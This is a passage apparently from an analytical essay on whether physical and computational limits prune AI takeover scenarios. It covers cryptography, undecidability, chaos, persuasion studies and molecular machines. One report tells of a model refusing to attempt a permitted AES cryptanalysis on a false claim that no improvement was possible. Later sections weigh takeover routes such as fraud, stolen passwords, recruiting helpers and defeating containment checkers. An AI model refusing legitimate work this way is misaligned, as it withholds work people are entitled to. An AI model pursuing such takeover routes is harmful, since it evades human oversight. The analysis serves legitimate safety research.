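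A data-centre AI chip of the mid-2020s uses roughly 2 × 10^-13 joules for a simple arithmetic operation, nearly a hundred million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases something like a thousand bits, so the real margin is closer to a factor of a hundred thousand, or about seventeen doublings of efficiency. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes a historical pace of one doubling every nineteen months. At that pace, conventional chips would reach the limit in about 26 years.

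Energy also limits speed. Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, gives a more rigorous basis for the limit. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram, with all of its mass counted as energy, this is four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

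| Limit | Formula | Value | Rough gap from a present AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer: heat per erased bit | k_B T ln 2 | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K | 10^5 |
| Bremermann: speed per kilogram | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second | 10^31 |
| Lloyd: speed per kilogram | 2E/πħ | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | 10^32 |
| Lloyd: speed per kilogram of ordinary matter | estimate from atomic interactions | 10^40 operations per second | 10^21 |

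Nobody expects to build a computer that reaches Lloyd's highest figure. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if this laptop-sized machine made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd therefore also gives a figure for ordinary matter, in which atoms store the bits and the forces between them do the computing. Such a computer would still be about 10^21 times as fast as a present chip. Brcic and Yampolskiy call most physics-based limits "quite loose" and leave out the details.

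The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence in an object of that size and power. None of these physical limits comes close to ruling out intelligence far beyond that level.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that physical and other limits might prevent a "singularity", a point after which machines redesign themselves and their intelligence grows exponentially. He still predicted, in 2016, that machines would surpass people within thirty or forty years. He wrote that physical laws will limit any thinking machine, and that complex systems may have limits of their own, much as brain size seems to limit how many stable relationships a primate can maintain. There is no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, but also little reason to assume that the limit is far above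 it.

Improvement might also level off well short of any physical limit. Walsh pointed out that if each generation of an AI improved by half as much as the one before, it could improve forever without doubling its original intelligence.

In reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) accepts that limits exist but argues that they may be too far away to matter in practice. Diminishing returns can also add up to an unlimited total. For example, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, although each term is smaller than the last.

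That is true, but the series takes more than 250 million terms to reach 20, so such growth would hardly look like an explosion. Neither series is evidence about AI, since nobody knows which, if either, describes how an AI would improve. Yampolskiy also suggested that the constants of physics might change over time, which is too speculative to count for much. His main point is stronger, and it matters more for catastrophic scenarios than for the singularity. An AI needs only enough intelligence to take over the world or help someone make a weapon, so a ceiling on intelligence prunes a scenario only if it lies below the level that scenario requires.

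### Trying every key

Trying every 256-bit key, the usual example of an infeasible task, is a case in which a physical limit really does bind. Suppose that an attacker tries the 2^256 keys one after another on a conventional computer that erases a single bit for each key. This is generous to the attacker, because testing a key takes thousands of operations. At room temperature, the search needs at least

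2^256 × k_B T ln 2 ≈ (1.2 × 10^77) × (2.9 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for nearly 3 × 10^22 years, about two trillion times the age of the universe. An attacker who could turn matter completely into energy would need nearly two billion Suns. Running the computer at 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of deep space, would reduce the energy needed only a hundredfold.

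With a shorter key, the same limit gives much less protection. Counting through 2^128 keys at Landauer's bound takes about 10^18 joules, or three days of the world's electricity. A 128-bit key is safe from such a search mainly because real chips are far less efficient than the bound. They might use a billion times as much energy per key, so the search would take millions of years of the world's electricity. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began, which is roughly the number of possible 400-bit keys.

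The 256-bit calculation is correct, but it assumes a conventional computer. Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, so in principle it can recover the energy it uses for each operation and give off no heat. Lloyd notes that real machines make errors, and that erasing each wrong bit takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy. If a reversible computer made one error for every ten billion keys it tried, the search would still need almost three trillion years of the Sun's output. But no physical law fixes the error rate at that level, and if the rate were low enough, speed would become the main obstacle. At Lloyd's speed for ordinary matter, a computer with the mass of the Earth would need about 60,000 years to complete the search, even at one operation per key.

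A quantum computer running Lov Grover's search algorithm, published in 1996, could find the right key in roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, or about 2^128 steps here. Heat then matters much less, but the steps have to happen in order. At a billion steps a second they would take about 10^22 years, and splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if the attacker can learn about the keys only by testing them.

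So a 256-bit key is safe from anyone who has to search for it, even with a reversible or a quantum computer.

### Shorter attacks

Counting the possible keys can't rule out a shortcut for breaking a cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a statement of 5 December that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Surviving those attempts is strong evidence that a cipher is secure if the people who tried were about as able as any future attacker. It is weaker evidence that the cipher would withstand an AI that is better at mathematics than they were.

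One example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, by using fewer steps rather than faster computers. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, gives its own account in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

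Even with the attack, larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break because the work still grows exponentially with the length of the key. Designers could restore the original security by doubling the key size, although this would remove much of the scheme's appeal. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect anything.

The same project shows how easily a lack of progress can look like a limit. One of the AI agents working on HAWK rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. When a researcher then asked for a better attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the model at first refused, claiming that no improvement was possible. After some encouragement, it found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. The attack poses no practical threat, because it works only on a weakened form of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of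 ten, and it requires the attacker to obtain the encryption of 2^105 chosen messages. Full AES remains unbroken.

In the December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption and related methods that internet users rely on. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the American standards for resisting quantum computers. Neither company has published its methods. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half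 of 2027 instead of several years later.

That cryptography was never an absolute barrier to AI, because it had weaknesses that nobody had found yet. An attacker can also often avoid the mathematics by stealing the key or exploiting mistakes in the software. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tested it on, including programming mistakes in encryption libraries.

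### Undecidable problems and hard problems

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. Alan Turing's 1936 example was whether a given program will eventually halt or run forever. If someone had a checker that was always right about this, they could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

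Walsh was right that no increase in computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable. But the theorem only rules out a method that works on every program, and people can often settle the particular cases they care about. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before halting among all programs of a certain size. No general method can identify them. When the paper came out, nobody had been able to show whether about forty very small programs, each with five internal states, would halt. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the question for every program of that size with a computer-checked proof.

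Other problems are decidable but take too long to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way of solving it would also give a fast way of solving every problem whose answers are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. However, an NP-hard problem need only be hard in some instances, and the ones that come up in practice may be easy.

Proof that a problem is NP-hard does not by itself show that an AI will be unable to solve the cases that matter in practice. Proteins, for example, are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in a simplified model that places the chain on a grid. Yet in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted roughly two-thirds of the structures in an international test with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements.

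The theorem is still true, but evolution tends to keep proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not the worst cases, and AlphaFold could learn from more than a hundred thousand known structures. Looking at nature would have exposed the mistake, since cells often fold proteins in less than a second and can't solve NP-hard problems by brute force either.

Walsh acknowledged that much of AI applies rules of thumb to problems that are intractable in the worst case. He replied that these methods also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to solve some problems well, even approximately. For example, one standard problem asks for a way to satisfy as many as possible of a long list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Random choices satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average, and guaranteeing a larger fraction on every list has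 been proved NP-hard. This result also concerns the worst case, so using it to argue against a scenario would require showing that the plan depends on solving worst-case instances.

Yampolskiy answered that an AI wouldn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. That seems correct, but his suggestion that quantum computers avoid most of the limits of complexity is less convincing. Quantum computers can't decide undecidable problems, and an exponential search still takes exponential time with Grover's algorithm.

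### A proved lower bound

A limit is most secure when someone has proved that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps. Such proofs are rare, but an important one appeared in November 2026 for matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the computing in modern AI systems. A matrix is a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two of them. Since 1969, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to fall eventually to 2, which would have meant that multiplying two matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down.

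In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Shpilka (2026) worked through it later that month in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the old conjecture that the exponent is 2 is false if the proof holds, and that a computer has checked part of the proof.

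Such a limit applies to anyone who has to multiply arbitrary large matrices exactly, however capable they are, but it doesn't rule out any AI scenario. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the school method takes 10^12 multiplications, while n^2.25 is only 10^9. This comparison ignores constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a better exponent is useless in practice. But the bound itself allows AI systems to use less computation than they do today. Their designers can also avoid the limit by using approximate answers or matrices with a special structure.

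The result also shows that people can misjudge limits in either direction. Experts expected matrix multiplication to have almost no barrier, but it turned out to have one, while HAWK's barrier turned out to be much lower than its reviewers thought. So when experts agree that something is hard but have no proof, that is a reason to give a scenario that depends on it less weight, but not to rule it out.

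### Limits on prediction and control

Many takeover stories feature an AI that foresees every human move. Wolpert ruled out a perfect version of this ability in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proving that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself before that future arrives. The theorem applies even to infinitely fast computers and does not depend on chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until they spoil a forecast.

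The proof resembles the liar paradox and can be illustrated with two computers. The first is asked whether the second will answer yes, and the second is asked whether the first will answer no. Suppose both answer correctly. If the first answers yes, the second must also answer yes, which means that the first answered no. If the first answers no, the second must also answer no, which means that the first did not answer no. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one computer must be wrong, however powerful they both are. Wolpert extended the result to observation and control, so no device can measure everything without error or bring about every requested result. People are physical systems too, so the theorem also guarantees that they will sometimes be wrong.

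Wolpert's theorem prunes any scenario that needs an infallible predictor, but it is hard to think of one that does. A chess player can beat almost everyone without knowing exactly what each opponent will do. The theorem would still hold if an AI were right about everything except a few self-referential questions, and it doesn't limit how often an AI could be right about the questions that matter in a conflict. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that such impossibility results become much less strict when predictions only have to be probably correct, and that Wolpert's later work, which allowed for chance, shows this.

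Alfonseca and colleagues used undecidability to challenge proposals for containing a dangerous AI. They imagine a checker that takes any program and its input and decides whether running it would harm people. A containment system would use the checker to block harmful programs and let all others run. To show that no such checker can exist, they construct a program that runs another program, T, and then does something harmful, so it causes harm only if T halts. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

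The proof is valid, but the conclusion that superintelligence "cannot be contained" depends on a strict definition of containment, in which a checker must judge every program correctly and let every harmless one run. A defender could give up the second requirement and block every program not shown to be safe. This is possible, though blocking many harmless programs would be a real drawback. Engineers already do something similar for systems such as railways, where they write software in a restricted form that they can analyse and verify. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people most want solved, such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove anything about how useful a restricted AI would be.

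The argument also applies to much of the software people already use. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people run billions of programs, confident that they are safe in practice. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they may well be right, since an AI with harmful aims could look for the cases its checker got wrong. But that reason for doubt depends on the AI's abilities and aims, which are not part of the theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy find a similar weakness in a proof that people can't control a superior intelligence, because it also applies to controlling any sufficiently complex agent, including another person or oneself.

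When used for pruning, these theorems limit attackers and defenders alike. If an AI can't predict people perfectly, people can't predict the AI perfectly either. If no checker can certify every program as harmless, an AI also can't certify every possible successor as loyal to its aims. Each side can still succeed by choosing cases it can analyse, and the theorems don't show which side would find that easier.

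### What these limits prune

Because of physical and computational limits, no AI will try every 256-bit key, be right about everything, coordinate instantly across the planet, or grow more intelligent without end in a finite amount of matter. A scenario that relies on one of these abilities needs a different explanation of how the AI wins.

None of the three main scenarios requires an AI to exceed physical or computational limits. In the biological weapons scenario, the AI gives advice, and natural pandemics show that pathogens capable of killing millions of people are physically possible. Autonomous replication requires copying software, which computers do constantly, and getting money and access to machines. An AI could try to get those through fraud or stolen passwords, without breaking any encryption. In the scenario of a takeover by molecular machines, no general argument can show that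 self-copying molecular machines are impossible, because living cells are an example of them. Narrower limits on energy and heat might still rule out particular designs.

Physical limits cap the computing power available in scenarios where an AI gains an overwhelming amount of it overnight, but the cap is very high. If perfectly efficient conventional computers ran at room temperature on all the electricity the world now generates, they could erase at most about 10^33 bits a second under Landauer's bound. A common but very uncertain estimate puts the human brain at the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. If each operation erases a thousand bits, that electricity could power the equivalent of about 10^15 brains, more than a hundred thousand for every person alive. How quickly anyone could build such computers depends on factories and power stations, and how much the extra thinking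 would achieve depends on what can be worked out without new observations or experiments.

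## Limits on prediction and information

Extra thinking helps only if there is enough information to think about. An AI with the capacity of 10^15 brains still couldn't predict the outcome of some events, because they depend on details too small for anyone to measure. It also couldn't know the result of an experiment that nobody has done, unless the result follows from things people already know. Both limits apply to every actor, and sceptics have used them to argue that no AI could carry out certain plans.

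### Chaos on a pinball table

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. AI Impacts illustrates this with a level, frictionless pinball table that has only three round disks, placed at the corners of a triangle. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two disks is L. Suppose the player knows the ball's path only to within a small sideways distance d. Because the disk is curved, two balls that arrive a distance d apart hit surfaces tilted at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R (in radians), and the bounce doubles it. The two paths then spread apart over a distance of at least L before the next disk, so the new uncertainty is at least

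(2L/R) × d.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows fivefold at every bounce, or about 244 million times (5^12) after 12 bounces. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

AI Impacts attributes the atomic limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which isn't quite right for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, the principle alone would allow a player to predict about twenty bounces. The atoms in the ball and the disks are always vibrating, so the practical limit is probably closer to twelve, and even twenty wouldn't help the player much.

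The same pattern holds for chaotic systems in general. An initial error δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how chaotic the system is. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so better measurement extends it very slowly. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after four bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only eight more bounces.

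Weather is the classic example. According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days, when historical averages for the same place give better predictions. Meteorologists usually put the ultimate limit at about two weeks. Averages often remain predictable for much longer, so a forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July can still safely say that July will be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

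### Which plans need a long forecast

Some AI takeover stories fail because the AI would have to forecast exactly how a long chain of events will pass through chaotic systems, which no intelligence can do for long. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this argument, which Jeffrey Heninger developed in a series of posts, to dismiss one kind of story as ridiculous. In these stories, an AI confined to a box says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with microscopic factories that can kill everyone.

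Almost certainly, nobody can make such forecasts for a system known to be chaotic. It's less clear that the people in the chain are chaotic in the relevant way. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically only in some conditions. Recordings from whole brains are unpredictable, but they don't show whether chaos or noise is responsible. Where neurons are chaotic, errors typically multiply in less than a second. If this chaos amplified atomic-scale differences until they affected behaviour, even the best possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original.

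Yet people are often predictable. Someone with a nine o'clock meeting usually turns up. AI Impacts accepts this and suggests several explanations. For example, the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, or the chaos may have stable statistics.

How many scenarios the argument rules out also depends on how many plans need an exact forecast. Long chains of subtle manipulation need one, and so does a plan in which the AI emulates a particular person, tries thousands of sentences on the copy and uses the one that worked. But the AI might manage with a rough imitation. A copy that drifted from the original after a second could still show which sentences were likely to work, if it reacted as that person typically would. AI Impacts points out that even a person's typical reactions might change chaotically, but makes no strong claim that they do.

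Limits on prediction don't rule out most of the biological weapons and autonomous replication scenarios. A terrorist who releases a contagious pathogen doesn't need to know who will infect whom, and engineers design computers so that copying a file gives the same result every time.

### Whether intelligence helps less over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a broader argument that doesn't require anything to be strictly impossible. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that the further ahead anyone tries to predict, the less a sophisticated method improves on a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that AI would have a large advantage over human engineers but little or none over human chief executives.

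This matters for loss of control because people will have AI too. Barak and Edelman imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. To take over, an AI with long-term goals would have to beat people helped by AI systems that have only short-term goals. It may not be able to do so if extra intelligence helps least with long-term strategy.

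Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. If it were, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, as did economists, at about 1.

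I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, but the reasons need separating.

 

The large-company executives scored almost the same as lawyers and political scientists, at about 0.9. Executives' scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. This looks more like evidence that intelligence helps in long-term work than that it doesn't. The scores cover only the human range, so they provide little information about a mind far outside it.

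AI Impacts shares the premise about chaos but argues that good rules of thumb for a chaotic world can be hard to discover. The best possible performance may therefore still take great skill, even if each extra bit of intelligence adds less. The Swedish figures might only mean that executives also need other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligent AI, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero. A reader of their essay added that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works.

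### Planning without prediction

The chaos argument cannot rule out every long plan, because people also live among chaotic systems and have landed on the Moon and run companies for centuries. To show that an AI could do little better than people, a sceptic would have to show that people already predict the world about as well as possible. Weather forecasts are evidence against that, since they improved for decades even though the atmosphere is chaotic.

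Planners can also avoid plans that require predicting chaotic systems. AI Impacts itself describes how professional pinball players do this: they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, so they don't have to predict a long series of bounces. An AI could similarly choose bribery or stolen passwords over a plan that depends on a remark passing through twenty conversations.

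Feedback is even more useful. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and put it back within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, and the player would then correct it again. The game could go on forever without the player ever needing to predict more than one bounce ahead.

However, steering requires continued access. An AI that loses contact after sending one message has to rely on a forecast, because it can't watch the results and respond. The chaos argument therefore gives some support to cutting off a suspect system quickly, but little reassurance about a system that talks to millions of people every day.

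### Persuasion as a test

Persuasion is one of the few abilities in takeover scenarios that researchers can measure safely. AI Impacts thinks its upper limit may be fairly low, and suggested checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have managed, but had not done so. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical, and compared persuading people to getting a dog to give up a bone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has since run large experiments. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to change their minds. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by an estimated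 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

Giving the model information about a person's views and background increased the persuasive effect by only 0.4 points, and the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing in training would add 1.6. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. AI Impacts was therefore probably right that simulating people isn't the best way to persuade them. But these results also weaken the argument that chaos sharply limits persuasion, because a method that barely depends on predicting individuals doesn't fail when they are unpredictable.

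*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics and prepared in advance.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
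| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

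So it is possible to be more persuasive than even the best human persuaders were, at least in writing. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

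Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away a few pence requires very little. A person who helped an AI deceive their employer could lose their job or their freedom, and these experiments don't show how often people would agree to do it. The experiments also involved strangers who had signed up to talk. The researchers recommend testing whether repeated conversations have a stronger effect.

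However, an AI looking for helpers wouldn't have to persuade everyone. If one person in ten thousand would agree, it could get a hundred helpers by approaching a million people, without needing to predict which hundred. Any of the other 999,900 might report it. A scenario in which an AI can talk anyone into anything deserves very little weight, but one in which it is more persuasive in writing than human recruiters and lobbyists requires no ability beyond what these experiments suggest.

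### Three frames of a falling apple

Some scenarios also assume that an AI could invent a new technology mostly by thinking. The best-known argument that thought alone can accomplish a great deal is Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, a civilisation full of Einsteins receives pictures from another universe at one bit per second. Its scientists study a few frames for decades and work out much of the senders' physics. They later persuade the slow-witted senders to give them internet access, and get one sender to mix the ingredients for molecular machines.

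Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of their observations. He wrote that a superintelligent AI with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He agrees that there is a limit, since one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But ten bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a thousand, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

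But those bits may have nothing to do with the question. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, titotal, a computational physicist, examines what the frames would show.

Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^-12 newtons. That force would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The essay's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the point. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder.

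The apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple lies below the picture. A simpler explanation would be that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Telling general relativity apart from Newton's theory is harder still. Astronomers did it with a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and with the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made without simulating Newtonian gravity or general relativity.

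Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said only that the AI would consider general relativity, and titotal admits that an AI could write down the equations while playing with mathematics. But an AI can't build anything reliable on a hypothesis it can't distinguish from thousands of others. titotal has the better argument on that point, because the frames don't contain the information needed to tell those hypotheses apart.

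This applies less to real AI systems, as titotal concedes, because they start with most of what people have published. Existing data can replace a lot of new laboratory work. AlphaFold, for instance, could predict protein structures only because biologists had already measured so many others. How far reasoning can replace experiment therefore depends on whether somebody has already collected the relevant data, perhaps for another purpose.

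### Where research gets stuck

AI has sped up the thinking part of science, and there are signs that testing is becoming the bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

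These are scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog could just mean they have more good ideas. But other evidence is consistent with their impressions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the biggest question for policymakers and science funders as how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

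If thinking takes 60% of a project's time and experiments take the other 40%, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, an AI would have to run experiments faster or need fewer of them.

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed, but only up to a point. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely explanations. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, but ten yes-or-no experiments are enough if each rules out half of the remaining explanations. No intelligence could reliably find the right explanation with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, scientists and their AI systems have to decide which ideas are worth testing.

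AI is already good at designing experiments and interpreting the results in at least one field. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research. The contestants did only the design and interpretation, and the same AI coding agent carried out the work for all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best human attempt achieved in 40. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

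The quality of the models' final results has grown much more slowly, doubling about every fifteen months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. An AI researcher can run many experiments in 40 hours on one chip, but a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and choosing better experiments doesn't make them grow faster.

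Efficient testing can also go wrong if the right explanation isn't among those being tested. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) found that AI systems can keep refining minor details of an incomplete theory, and never look where something unexpected is happening, if they favor simple models and run experiments where those models disagree. The paper recommends spreading early experiments widely and then concentrating on anomalies, so some early experiments may find nothing.

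Choosing which problem to work on is another skill. Anthropic tested it with pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A scenario in which an AI invents a new technology overnight should be considered less likely if the technology depends on facts that nobody has measured. The missing measurements matter much less if the AI has months and a laboratory. Experiments take equipment, materials and usually people, so others may notice a secret project. But an AI that a company had put in charge of its research could run many experiments openly, as part of its job.

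## Takeover by molecular machines

Of the three main scenarios, takeover by molecular machines depends most on an AI inventing something that nobody has built. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In his scenario, an AI with internet access orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and gets a person who doesn't know who the customer is to mix them. The proteins assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These bacteria-sized machines are made of something like diamond and copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air. They drift around the world on the wind, get into everyone's blood and kill everyone at once.

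Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model". He means that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably think of something better, so objecting that a real AI would use another method doesn't refute him. The scenario illustrates the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with a modest connection to the world could easily gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. But it sets a lower bound only if such machines can be built. If they can't, the claim needs other support.

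This scenario has five requirements. Such machines must be possible, and the AI must be able to design them. Someone must be able to make the first one with existing tools. The machines must then copy themselves outdoors, where nobody supplies them with prepared materials. And all this must happen quickly and quietly enough that people don't stop it.

### Building with molecules

Yudkowsky wrote that detailed analysis already supports what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds" for this technology. The most detailed analysis is by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by holding molecules in exact positions. According to *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a page from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he made the full technical case in his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

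In ordinary chemistry, molecules mix in a liquid or gas and collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead press one reactive molecule against another at the spot where they should join. Open Philanthropy lists his targets as a precision of about 0.1 nanometres (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and more than a million operations a second. Drexler told the foundation that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

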